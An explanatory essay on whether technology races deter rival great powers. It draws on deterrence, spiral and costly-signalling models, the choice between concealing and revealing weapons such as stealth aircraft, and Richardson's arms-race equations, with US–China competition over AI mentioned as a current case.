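# Do Technology Races Deter? Signalling Between Great Powers, with AI as a Case

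## What a technology race is and how it might deter a rival

A technology race is a competition in which states each try to develop or field an advanced technology before a rival does, whether or not the technology is a weapon. Britain and Germany raced in battleships before 1914, the United States and the Soviet Union raced in nuclear weapons after 1945, and the United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence. Governments give several reasons for racing. One is that it deters the rival, because a state that competes visibly, and especially one that leads, shows strength and determination that make the rival hesitate to attack or challenge it.

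In *Arms Races*, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) compared the old adage that whoever wants peace should prepare for war with the newer one that arms races inevitably lead to war, and asked under what conditions each holds. Charles Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, describes the standard policy advice today for a state that faces a "greedy" rival (one that wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety). The state should strengthen its military advantages, communicate its resolve and weaken the rival economically and politically. He adds that matters are less simple when the rival is insecure, and much of the argument about technology races is about whether it is.

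### Racing in numbers and racing in kind

In an arms race, two or more rivals rapidly build up their militaries, each partly in response to the others. The United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s, but apparently not in response to any other power, so Huntington left that expansion off his list of arms races. Technology races and arms races overlap, but states can also race for a technology whose uses are mainly civilian, or run an arms race by ordering more of the rifles they already have.

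Where technology races overlap with arms races, the usual starting point is still Huntington's distinction between quantitative and qualitative races. In a quantitative race each side adds more of the same, as France and Germany did when they enlarged their armies between 1871 and 1914. In a qualitative race each side replaces its weapons with new kinds, as Britain and France did in the 1850s and 1860s, when steam warships and then ironclads made older fleets obsolete. Huntington thought qualitative races safer because they tend to even out the two sides' power and place a lighter burden on their people.

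Huntington argued that rough equality between rivals makes war less likely, and that rapid innovation does too because it keeps restoring that equality. In a race to build more weapons, the richer or more determined side eventually pulls ahead, and the side about to lose may prefer to fight while it still can. New kinds of weapons restart the contest, and neither side stays ahead for long because scientists working separately on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. By Huntington's count, the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb but only ten months to match the hydrogen bomb.

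The argument from burden is that larger forces take more men and taxes each year, and governments arouse hostility towards the enemy to get them. A qualitative race mostly moves money from old weapons to new ones, and it occupies scientists and specialist firms more than the mass of the population. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. It fell again between 1903–04 and 1908–09, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million, as the navy brought in the Dreadnought, a battleship armed throughout with heavy guns. These two falls are weak evidence, though, because governments also cut navies for other reasons, and the Liberal government that took office in 1905 wanted to cut spending anyway.

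The editor of a 1987 reprint of Huntington offered a simpler explanation of why races in numbers end in war more often than races in quality. A government that intends to fight soon buys more of the weapons that already work, while one that expects years of peace can afford long research. On this reading, the expectation of peace leads to the qualitative race, and the race itself does little to prevent war. Stephen Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, argues that the risk of war grows with the advantage of striking first. A new weapon that increases this advantage could therefore endanger even evenly matched rivals.

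Huntington's argument gives little support to a government that hopes to deter a rival by leading in technology. He thought technology races were safe because leads are short, and wrote of qualitative superiority that "once achieved it is always lost". He also thought war was most likely in the opening phase of a race, and that the danger rises just before superiority passes from one side to the other. By his account, a state that relies on a technological lead for its safety will soon lose that lead, and the danger of war will rise as its rival catches up.

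### When a threat deters

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect that acting will fail or cost too much. Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, puts the basic condition in terms of expected value: the punishment that the rival expects must outweigh what it expects to gain. Written out, the rival holds back when

p × C > q × G

where p is the probability that the defender carries out its threat, C is the cost to the rival if it does, q is the probability that the rival's action succeeds and G is the gain if it succeeds. Suppose that the gain is worth 100, the chance of success is one half and the threatened cost is 200. The rival then holds back only if it puts the chance of punishment above one quarter.

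All four quantities are the rival's estimates, and a defender can put its effort into changing the wrong one. Japan's leaders in 1941 were sure that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor. Many of them expected a limited war and a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia, so their estimate of p was about right and their estimate of C was much too low. In the 1960s American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam believable. The North believed them and was willing to fight the war they threatened.

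A race can affect more than one part of this calculation. Better weapons may lower the rival's chance of success or increase the damage the defender can inflict. Both are matters of capability, which is what a state could do if it fought. The probability p also depends on resolve, which is a state's willingness to make sacrifices over an issue, including going to war. Racing may raise the rival's estimate of p if the rival takes the effort as a sign that the state would make other sacrifices too.

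The simple condition leaves the price of doing nothing at zero, however, and Jervis argues that here defenders go wrong most readily. They picture a rival tempted by gains, with a wide choice of other courses. Often the rival believes that it will suffer grave losses if it stays still. China in the autumn of 1950, as American troops advanced through North Korea, did not think that it was choosing between war and a tolerable status quo; it expected its position to crumble. His point can go into the formula as a further term, L, for the loss that the rival expects from holding back:

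p × C > q × G + L

With the earlier numbers and the chance of punishment now at 0.4, the rival's expected punishment is 80 and its expected gain is 50, so it is deterred. If the defender then races ahead, the threatened punishment might rise from 200 to 250 and the expected punishment to 100. But if the rival also comes to fear losing 60 by waiting while the gap widens, its incentive to act rises to 110 and deterrence fails, although the threat has grown. The figures are invented, but this mechanism is at issue throughout the debate on racing.

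### Capability, resolve and intentions

How large L becomes depends on what the rival thinks the leading state intends to do with its lead. A rival can thus learn about capability, resolve and intentions from a technology race, and it may be reassured about one while being alarmed about another.

British views of German air power in the 1930s mixed judgements of capability with judgements of intentions. British officials overestimated the damage that each ton of bombs would do by a factor of 25, and they believed that Germany had built its air force to destroy cities, when its main task was to support troops on the ground. Jervis shows that both sides of the argument over Hitler used the inflated figures. Those who wanted to appease him took them as proof that war would be ruinous. Those who wanted to resist him reasoned that Germany was building more than its defence required and must therefore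 be aggressive, and they called for a larger British air force. Much of the caution that German air power produced in London therefore came from British misjudgements.

An action can also show a state's resolve while exposing its weakness, or show its capability while revealing little about its resolve. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) describes a state that fights a war it knows it will lose in order to impress third countries. The defeat exposes its weakness, but onlookers learn that it will fight even from a weak position. Similarly, a country that starves its civilian economy to keep up in a race shows both its determination and the limits of its means. A rich country that leads without strain shows that it is capable but reveals rather little about what it would endure, since the lead required little sacrifice. The theory of costly signals, which concerns actions that a less resolved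 or weaker state would find too burdensome to copy, starts from this point.

British politicians in the 1930s disagreed about what would deter Hitler. Sir Thomas Inskip, who coordinated British defence, held that economic stability was itself a deterrent, which Britain would lose at once if other countries detected signs of strain. Churchill wanted a much larger army, which he thought was one of the surest supports of peace. Jervis judges that neither side tried as hard as it might have to learn how Hitler saw the world.

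It is also unclear how far a reputation for resolve in one area extends to others. A government that spends heavily to lead in one technology may hope its rival will infer that it is ready to fight over some distant territory. The rival will draw that inference only if its leaders think of resolve as a general trait, and Jervis wrote in the early 1980s that scholars knew remarkably little about how anyone forms such judgments. The rival may look instead at what the territory is worth to the state threatening to defend it, in which case it learns nothing from the race about that state's readiness to fight there.

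### Two models of how wars begin

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out the two main accounts of how misjudgement leads to war. In the deterrence model, based on the Second World War, war comes when an aggressive state underestimates others' willingness to fight. The defenders may encourage this mistake by offering compromises that the aggressor takes for weakness. In the spiral model, based on the First World War, war comes when two states that could have settled their differences exaggerate each other's hostility. Each makes threats to protect itself and takes the other's threats as evidence of aggression. Jervis concedes that neither war quite fits its model. He thinks the Second World War would have come even if Hitler had judged his opponents correctly.

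The spiral grows out of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, attributes the dilemma to international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, which makes it hard for them to achieve even the goals they share. The dilemma alone can cause a spiral, since a state may be right that its neighbour's new weapons endanger it. Misperception makes the spiral worse. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describe the usual sequence. Leaders believe that circumstances forced their own hostile acts on them, assume that the other side knows this, and so mistake its reaction for unprovoked malice. They then conclude that their first measures were too mild.

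Under the extended formula, the same build-up can help against one rival and do harm against another. If a state widens its lead in some military technology, a rival that is greedy but feels safe has less chance of an easy gain and expects to lose more by trying, while L stays near zero, so deterrence improves. A rival that is not greedy but feels insecure had no plan to attack, and for it the lead mainly changes L. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that insecurity makes such states less willing to compromise and more confrontational in crises, and gives them more reason to start a war before their position gets worse.

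Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defence, once argued that the United States should arm whatever Russia's intentions. If the Russians were aggressive, it would need the arms; if they were not, it would only have wasted money. The second claim holds for a rival that is not greedy and stays secure while the other side arms. If the rival is insecure, the mistake may start a spiral. Glaser also points to a type of state that the deterrence and spiral models both overlook, one that is both greedy and insecure. A technological lead both deters and provokes such a state, and which effect is stronger depends on how greedy and how frightened it is.

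Jervis concludes that the two camps disagree mostly about the rival's intentions. Two analysts can accept both models and still disagree about a given race, because one thinks the adversary wants conquest and the other thinks it wants safety. The evidence rarely settles the matter, partly because the adversary may not understand its own aims. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, some aggressors do not see themselves as aggressors, and firmness towards them can be riskier than firmness towards a state that understands its own aims.

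The same notes contain an argument for racing. Concessions are most dangerous when they add to the rival's power to take more, because the rival may then widen its aims. A technology with broad military and economic uses seems to add to power in this way, so a state that lets its rival lead in it may change what the rival wants as well as what it can do. This is a serious reason to compete, but it concerns the balance of power and would apply even if the rival learned nothing about anyone's resolve.

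### Three questions for any race

To find out whether a race deterred a rival, analysts have to ask whether the rival saw the effort, what it inferred, and whether it then acted with more or less restraint. Governments tend to skip the second question because they usually believe their own intentions are obvious to everyone, especially when those intentions are peaceful.

Rivals may not see each other's strength clearly. Huntington made the availability of information a precondition of any arms race, but showed that this information is often bad. In 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, and the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. Secrecy can also hide a real lead, which then deters nobody. Rivals tend to notice alarming events more than restraint, because new weapons and crises are dramatic, while restraint can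 look like nothing happening. Jervis gives the example of the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, which made little impression abroad.

The rival's later conduct is the hardest evidence to interpret. A state that stays quiet may have been deterred, or may never have meant to act. Growing hostility is also ambiguous. Conflict between the United States and Japan rose steadily through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis denies that this was a spiral, although it looks like one. In his account, Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, the United States preferred fighting to allowing that dominance, and their threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis later came to a similar view of the Cold War, concluding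 that the security dilemma, central to much of his own work, had not caused it.

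## Models of when spending or display convinces a rival

A government that would back down in a crisis still has reason to claim that it would fight, so its rival learns little from the claim. Theorists have therefore looked for actions that would convince a rival. Most of them start from a 1973 paper on job markets by the economist Michael Spence. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is before hiring. But if able people find a degree easier to earn, it can be demanding enough that only they think it worth the effort. Employers can then take the degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

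### What a signal has to cost

The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose a rival is thinking of challenging a state over a disputed island. The rival does not know whether the state is resolute and would fight, or irresolute and would hand the island over. The table gives the state's payoffs in arbitrary units.

| | If the rival leaves it alone | If the rival challenges it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute state | 10 | 3 (it fights) |
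| Irresolute state | 4 | 0 (it yields) |

Now suppose the rival leaves alone any state that has paid for a visible signal and challenges any state that has not. If the signal has a net cost of c, the resolute state pays when 10 − c > 3, or c < 7, and the irresolute state pays when 4 − c > 0, or c < 4. A net cost between 4 and 7 therefore separates the two, because only the resolute state pays. The rival is then right to treat a state that pays as resolute and has no reason to change its behaviour. Neither state pays if the net cost is above 7, and both pay if it is below 4.

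Both states pay the same price for the signal here, but they gain different amounts from it. Being left alone is worth 7 more than being challenged to the resolute state and only 4 more to the irresolute one, so the signal shows how much a state cares about the island. In Spence's job-market model, the difference is in cost instead, because the signal costs able people less than it costs less able people.

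A signal that costs little does not deter a rival that would otherwise challenge. Suppose that the rival gains 6 if the state yields and loses 4 if it fights. The rival will then challenge whenever it puts the chance that the state is resolute below 60 per cent. If the signal costs only 2, resolute and irresolute states will both send it, so the rival learns nothing from it. A rival that began at 50 per cent will still challenge, and one that began at 70 per cent will hold back, as it would have done without the signal.

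In the example, the rival must notice the signal and know roughly what it cost. The rival must also want the island, but not enough to fight a resolute owner.

### Signals that pay for themselves

Technology races can fail as signals of resolve because the signal depends on net cost. Suppose a state tries to show resolve with a research programme costing 6, which lies inside the separating range. If the programme then earns back 5 through commercial sales, its net cost is only 1. An irresolute state would end up with 4 − 1 = 3 by copying it, against 0 if it did nothing and faced a challenge. It would therefore copy the programme, and a rival could no longer use the spending to tell the two states apart. To separate them again, a programme that earned back 5 would have to cost between 9 and 12.

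Many technologies that states race to develop, such as computer chips, satellites and jet engines, have both civilian and military uses. The stronger the commercial case for developing them, the less a rival can infer about a state's resolve from its decision to do so. A government also weakens the signal when it tells its own taxpayers that the programme will recover its cost, because the rival hears this too. What a rival can infer from spending on AI therefore depends partly on how far that spending pays for itself.

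The rival also has to rely on its own estimate of the programme's return. If it expects the programme to lose money, it may overestimate the state's resolve, and if it expects large profits, it may miss a real sacrifice. Recoverable costs differ enough from sunk costs that experimenters have since tested the two separately, along with costs paid in instalments.

A rival can still learn something about a state's capability from a profitable programme. Suppose that only a state with strong industry could earn back 5 of the programme's cost of 6. A state with weak industry would bear the full cost, and would accept it only if it were resolute. The rival can then conclude that a state running the programme is either industrially strong or resolute, but it cannot tell which. If it already knows that the state has strong industry, as with the United States and China, it learns nothing about resolve.

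### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two ways leaders can make a threat believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making a public threat or commitment, so that voters and other domestic audiences will punish them if they fail to carry it out. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost.

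Fearon analysed a game for each method and found that, in equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then fail to respond when challenged. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

The island example shows why tying hands is both attractive and dangerous. A resolute state that spends 5 on a signal and deters its rival ends up with 5. If its leader deters the rival with a public promise instead, the state keeps the full 10, because the penalty falls only on a leader who backs down. Now suppose fighting is worth −3 to the irresolute state, so it prefers to yield and get 0. If its leader makes a promise that carries a penalty of 5 if broken, backing down is worth −5, and the state will fight if challenged. The promise therefore creates the risk of a war the state would otherwise have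 avoided. Money spent in advance has no such effect, because it is gone whether the state later yields or fights.

In both games the rival correctly infers from the cost of the signal what kind of state would send it. When leaders tie their hands, the rival also has to understand another country's politics well enough to judge how much breaking a promise would hurt them. Fearon recognised that this reasoning sometimes fails to rule out bluffing in practice, and left open why.

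A research programme is mostly a sunk cost. A leader can add an audience cost by publicly promising that the country will be first. Voters might then punish the leader for losing the race, but the promise gives them no new reason to punish the leader for abandoning an ally. On Fearon's results, then, a government that races to show resolve over territory has chosen the less efficient of the two methods, though it may be the one less likely to lead to war.

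### When arms do both

Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that military measures rarely fit only one of these categories. Troops and weapons cost money whatever happens, but they also raise a state's chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive than giving way. Slantchev found it hard to think of a military measure that only sinks costs, except perhaps exercises far from any likely battlefield.

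He built a model in which both effects operate. One state holds a territory and another may want it. The holder does not know how much the challenger values it, only that the value lies between 0 and 1. The holder chooses how heavily to arm, and the challenger sees this and either accepts the situation or arms in turn. The holder then gives in or resists. If it resists, the challenger attacks or backs down. In his numerical examples, every value the challenger might place on the territory is equally likely, and each side's chance of victory is roughly its share of the combined forces, so a holder with forces of 0.25 facing a challenger with forces of 0.50 wins about one time in three.

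In one example, the holder values the territory at 0.6 and the challenger's cost of war is high, at 0.35. The holder arms lightly, at 0.07, and accepts the risk of a challenge. Challengers who value the territory at less than 0.33 stay out. All the others arm at 0.33, and the holder gives up the territory without a fight. Challengers who value it at between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, because they would back down if the holder resisted.

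These bluffers make up 9 per cent of all possible challengers and 13 per cent of those who arm. The holder knows this but still gives in, because 87 per cent of those who arm are genuine and the challenger's new forces have made war less promising for the holder. The holder could have deterred every bluffer by arming at about 0.28 from the start, but this would have cost more than it was worth. Bluffing was impossible in Fearon's games partly because resolute leaders could raise their audience costs as high as they liked without incurring them. Arms cost money at every step, so a resolute state stops at a level that bluffers can afford to match.

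The result changes when the challenger's cost of war is low, at 0.01. The holder now arms at 0.25 and no challenger bluffs. Challengers who value the territory at less than 0.36 stay out, those who value it at 0.55 or more arm so heavily that the holder gives in, and those in between fight. The risk of war is 19 per cent at the outset and 30 per cent once the challenger has armed. Earlier theorists generally held that a state with more to gain from war gets better terms but runs a greater risk of fighting. In this model, the challengers who value the territory most spend the most on arms and get it peacefully.

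Slantchev also showed that spending can create resolve as well as reveal it. Suppose the holder knows that the challenger values the territory at 0.5 and that war would still do the challenger little damage. The holder could expect at best −0.02 from war, so before arming it would do better to hand over the territory and get 0. But once it has spent 0.37 on arms, it would get −0.37 by giving in and about −0.05 by fighting. It would now fight, and the challenger backs down.

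This model is probably the best theoretical support for the view that building arms deters, but it applies poorly to a research race because it depends on forces that are ready when the dispute arises. Slantchev observes that most wars are short, so the forces at hand matter more than long-term potential. A laboratory lead that may produce weapons in ten years barely changes the odds of winning a war today. Deterrence also requires the holder to know how much the challenger values the territory. When the holder is unsure, it arms at only 0.25, which is too little to stop a challenger who values the territory at 0.5, and war follows.

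In Slantchev's model, a challenger who accepts the status quo gets exactly 0, however heavily the holder has armed. The term L in the extended deterrence formula, which stands for the loss a rival expects from holding back, is therefore always zero. The challengers differ in how much they want the territory, but none arms because it fears what the holder will do next.

### Do leaders tie their hands?

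Slantchev also had doubts about audience costs. He thought scholars had not convincingly explained why domestic audiences would punish a leader who backed down. The punishment must also be severe enough to make peace worse than war, an assumption he called "heroic". In the island example, if fighting is worth −3, a penalty of 5 for backing down is enough to commit the state. If fighting might mean nuclear war and is worth −1,000, a leader facing the same penalty will break the promise, and the rival knows it.

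In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states do not tie their hands at all. The idea that they do goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s asked how the United States could credibly threaten a nuclear war that would also destroy it. He and others wrote that states could make such threats credible by signing alliance treaties, stationing small forces abroad whose deaths would force their government to intervene, or creating a risk that a crisis would escalate by accident. States could also give the power to start a war to a computer or to a leader who seemed mad.

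Drawing mainly on Cold War crises, Reiter contends that leaders avoid commitments that tie their hands because they want to be able to stay out of what he calls the wrong war. They make promises that leave them a way out. He and Fearon disagree mainly about how much weight to give the worst outcome. Tying hands may bring better results on average, but a leader who fears nuclear war may not be willing to decide on that basis.

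If Reiter is right, competing in technology appeals to leaders because it lets them spend heavily and look determined while staying free to decide whether to fight. But a rival can see that they are still free to stay out of a war, so a technology programme gives it little evidence that they would enter one.

### Showing or hiding a new capability

The Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as the Dead Hand, that could launch a nuclear strike automatically. Writers on tied hands often use it as an example, but Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that Moscow kept it secret for some time. During that time it could not deter anyone. Secrecy is more often a problem for signalling capability than resolve, because a state usually keeps its resolve after showing it, while a new weapon may lose its value once the rival knows how it works.

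Strategists have long disagreed about whether to reveal new weapons. Jensen (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, contrasts two positions from the Cold War and after. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed in 1987 that the United States reveal capabilities to exploit Soviet fears of its technology. The political scientist Robert Axelrod saw little point in this because he thought a new weapon was most useful when saved for war.

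Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, examine when a state should hide a military capability and when it should reveal it. They study what they call clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their military value if the enemy finds a countermeasure. Such a capability usually exploits a weakness that the rival may repair if the state reveals the capability. But if the state hides it, the rival will misjudge the balance of power and will not be impressed. Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long think that a long peacetime competition changes this, because the political gains from revealing can build up over years without war.

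Their answer depends on how unique the capability is and how well the rival is likely to respond. States should be readier to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the rival can counter it. Put as a formula, revealing pays when

B > V × s × (1 − r)

where B is the political benefit of revealing, V is the capability's value in war, s is the probability that the rival finds a countermeasure and r is the share of the lost value that the state could replace by other means. Suppose that V is 100, s is one half and B is 20. If the state could replace 80 per cent of what it lost, revealing would cost it 10 on average, and it should reveal. If it could replace nothing, revealing would cost it 50, and it should keep the secret. If the chance of a countermeasure were only one in ten, it could reveal even a unique capability, at a cost of 10. The formula and figures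 are only an illustration of their argument.

Some weapons lose far more than others when a state displays them. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) observe in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that states have traditionally been free to display nuclear weapons because there is no effective countermeasure and everyone can see how destructive they are. But if a state reveals a secret way into an enemy's computers, the enemy may be able to close it in days.

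Green and Long draw their evidence from American efforts to find Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, and they report that it fits their two predictions. Holmes (2020) writes in *Article Review 145* that the Soviet navy's early missiles had a short range, so its submarines had to patrol fairly close to American shores, and that they later stayed in "bastions" near home, where Soviet ships, aircraft and shore-based missiles could protect them.

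Holmes attributes the withdrawal partly to better Western methods of hunting submarines. But he adds that Soviet missiles had a longer range by then, so the submarines no longer needed to go far, and that the Soviet Union had always preferred defence. The case still suggests that Moscow took account of the American capability. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, because the submarines could still fire their missiles from home waters and the Soviet Union had made its nuclear forces harder to attack.

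Holmes also thinks the choice between revealing and concealing is rarely all or nothing. A state can let its rivals know that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical details of the missile. Secrecy also has military drawbacks, because crews who cannot practise with a weapon will use it badly. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France developed so secretly in the 1860s that its army had little chance to learn how to use it. The gun made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

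Green and Long's rule seems to depend on the rival being able to judge what it sees. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of the two Cold War navies. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the decks of their warships, while the Americans put their missiles in silos inside the hull. The American ships were better, but the Soviet ones looked more dangerous. A state with the stronger weapon may therefore look weaker, especially to politicians and third countries.

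Revealing a capability also risks diffusion, the spread of the technology to other states. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) is a published exchange on this risk, in which Green and Long reply to their critics. Diffusion is a problem for a theory built around countermeasures, because every state has reason to copy a weapon that nobody can counter. The atomic bomb was such a weapon, and the Soviet Union soon matched it. A state that reveals a capability has to count copying as a separate loss, which may remain large even when s in the formula is close to zero. The loss is likely to be larger for more general technologies, because a rival that copies one gains more than a single weapon.

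### Selective disclosure and the stealth aircraft

Mahnken, who heads an American defence think tank, sees a broader purpose for display. A state can reveal a capability to make a rival more cautious, or to provoke a response that wastes the rival's money. He suggests that before revealing anything, a state should consider how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly it can find a counter, how much effort the counter will take, and how soon the state can make its own next move.

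He distinguishes three ways of developing a weapon. In a standard programme, the government announces the project at the start, and the rival watches it take shape. In a classified programme, it hides the project to delay the rival's response. In selective disclosure, it reveals or demonstrates a capability to get a reaction, and may exaggerate or even invent it.

The American B-1 bomber was a standard programme, designed to fly low and fast under Soviet radar. American strategists knew that the Soviet Union was unusually anxious about its airspace and spent about 15 per cent of its military budget on air defence, so they had good reason to expect the bomber to make it spend more. The Soviet Union also built the Tu-160, a bomber that looks much like the B-1, and Mahnken says the B-1 influenced its development.

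The United States developed stealth aircraft, which are very hard to detect on radar, mostly in secret. But *Aviation Week* reported the first studies in June 1975, so the Soviet Union knew of the idea almost from the start. A small demonstrator began flying in 1977 and proved nearly invisible to radar, including Soviet equipment. On 22 August 1980, Defence Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The first operational stealth aircraft, the F-117, entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until 10 November 1988, twelve days before it displayed the larger B-2 bomber. Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2.

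In effect the United States revealed the technology and hid the aircraft, much as Holmes recommends. American intelligence knew how far behind the Soviet Union was, partly from Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer who spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. A 1985 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. Under Green and Long's rule, the low chance of a countermeasure was a reason to reveal more. Yet the government kept the F-117 secret for three more years. In 1986 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to expose the aircraft by using it against Libya.

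Domestic politics also affected the timing. Brown made his announcement during a presidential campaign, partly to answer criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1. Officials also had a practical reason to disclose the programme in 1980, since it would soon need budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, and it waited until just after the 1988 election to show the F-117. A rival that treats each disclosure as a calculated message may therefore read too much into it.

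The effect of stealth on Soviet behaviour is harder to establish. Mahnken reports that the Soviet military increased its spending on air defence by 8 per cent a year after the F-117 entered service. Weinberger claimed in 1987 that the American ability to enter Soviet airspace had already cost the Soviet Union the equivalent of more than $120 billion, but he was defending his own budget, and the Soviet Union had spent heavily on air defence since 1945. Even if the figures are right, they show that the Soviet Union responded to the American effort by spending more, not that it became less willing to challenge the United States.

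Trying to waste a rival's money can conflict with trying to deter it. A government that wants its rival to give up hopes its lead will discourage new spending, while one that wants to impose costs hopes to provoke more. Mahnken's example of ideal cost imposition is the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, which the Soviet Union developed at great expense in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft. A government that claims its technology race both discourages its rival and drains its money needs separate evidence for at least one of the claims.

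Selective disclosure also revives the problem of bluffing. In 1955 the Soviet air force flew its few M-4 bombers past spectators at a parade in a way that made them look like many more. Mahnken himself suggests that the United States might hint at capabilities that do not exist. Spence's logic also implies that a display shows capability only if a state without that capability could not have staged it. A test that rival sensors can track is better evidence than a parade, and a parade is better evidence than a speech. If states bluff often, their rivals should discount everything they show, including real capabilities.

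Mahnken describes a rival state as a collection of bureaucracies with habits and fears that an opponent can learn to exploit. Such a rival is less calculating than the one in Slantchev's model and harder to impress than governments sometimes hope. Exploiting its habits and fears requires detailed knowledge of how it makes decisions. Mahnken says the United States needed decades of intensive study to understand Soviet decision-making and has made no comparable effort with China or Russia.

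### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

The models of display so far concern long competitions. In December 2024 Jensen and his colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published a model of a crisis between two states, an aggressor and a defender. Neither state knows exactly how strong or determined the other is. Jensen's team identified three situations in which it is rational for a state to reveal a secret weapon.

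A state can reveal a weapon instead of applying military pressure. This works when the state is much stronger than its rival, and the rival is rational but does not know this. If the Philippines kept challenging China in the South China Sea, for instance, China could correct the Philippines' estimate of the military balance by revealing a new weapon instead of sending more warships. The rival must also notice and understand the display, so the state must know how its rival collects and uses intelligence.

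A state can also reveal a weapon to reduce the risk from a reckless rival of about the same strength. Jensen draws on prospect theory, the psychological finding that people who think they are losing gamble more. If China's leaders, worried about economic decline or their own position, blockaded Taiwan in the hope that the United States would not respond, the United States could reveal a hidden weapon to remind them of the danger and give them time to reconsider.

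A state may also reveal a weapon to compensate for failure elsewhere. When its army does badly in one war, rivals outside that war lower their estimate of its power. Jensen applies this to Russia, whose losses in Ukraine gave it a reason to show off new weapons to NATO. Rivals in this case are still judging the balance of power, and the display has to outweigh what they have seen on the battlefield.

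Mahnken is more sceptical about revealing weapons in a crisis. He thinks a new weapon is unlikely to override the political reasons that brought two states to the point of war, and that states do better to reveal capabilities in peacetime. Jensen concedes that political leaders and officials tend to inflate threats and that revealing a weapon under pressure can cause escalation. The CSIS report also presents its results in prose, so readers cannot easily trace how much each result depends on its assumptions.

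The use of display to reduce risk is the most open to question. L is large for a leader who gambles because their position already seems to be collapsing. The new weapon makes the gamble more dangerous, but it may also raise L by showing that the other side is stronger than the leader had thought. The CSIS paper predicts that the first effect will prevail, and its remedy for a misread signal is better intelligence and more careful diplomacy. But a rival that reads the signal correctly may still decide that waiting is too dangerous.

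## Models of how racing breeds fear

Other theorists begin with the fear that Slantchev's model leaves out. The earliest was Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, who in 1919 described an arms race between two states with a pair of equations. If x is one state's armaments and y is its rival's, they change over time as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms restrains it. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. With grievances on both sides, arms settle at a steady level if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the burdens outweigh the reactions. Otherwise arms grow without limit.

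Let a, b, g and h all equal 1. If k and l are 0.5, each state stops building at 2 units of arms, since 0.5 × 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. If k and l are 0.9, each stops at 10. At 1.2 they never stop, and two states that begin with nothing have about 9 units each after five years and 32 after ten. Larger grievances raise the level at which arms settle but do not affect whether they settle. Goodwill, represented by negative g and h, does not always prevent a race. If g and h are −1 while k and l are 1.2, two states with fewer than 5 units each will disarm, and two with more than 5 will race.

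A government that expects its lead to discourage a rival is in effect assuming that the rival's l is negative, meaning the rival builds less as the leader builds more. If l is −0.5 and the other values are the same as in the first example, the leader settles at 1.2 units and the rival at 0.4. Richardson assumed instead that each side builds more as the other does. *Lewis F Richardson*, an introduction to his work from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports the economist Ron Smith's view that some evidence supports the model for pairs of countries such as India and Pakistan.

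### Letting states choose

Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races* that the states in Richardson's model react automatically and never decide whether to attack. They also hold no beliefs, so they respond to a frightened neighbour exactly as they would to a greedy one. The model leaves out technology too, because a single number stands for all of a state's arms, whether new or obsolete.

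In Fearon's model, two identical states choose in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attacker wins if it has at least r times as many as the defender. If the states value conquest enough and are patient enough, they build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(r − 1). That is one unit if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, three units at 1.5 to one, and eleven at 1.1 to one.

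In this model a race can end in a stable peace. In a richer version, though, the two states may fight at the outset because they expect the build-up to cost more than it is worth. States that are slow to notice each other's build-up must also arm more heavily to be safe, because a rival could get further ahead before they reacted. A secret technology programme should therefore lead both sides to arm more heavily than an open one would.

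In Fearon's model, however, states know what their rivals want, so a build-up never changes one state's view of another's aims. The spiral that Jervis described without a formal model depends on that change.

### Fear without bias

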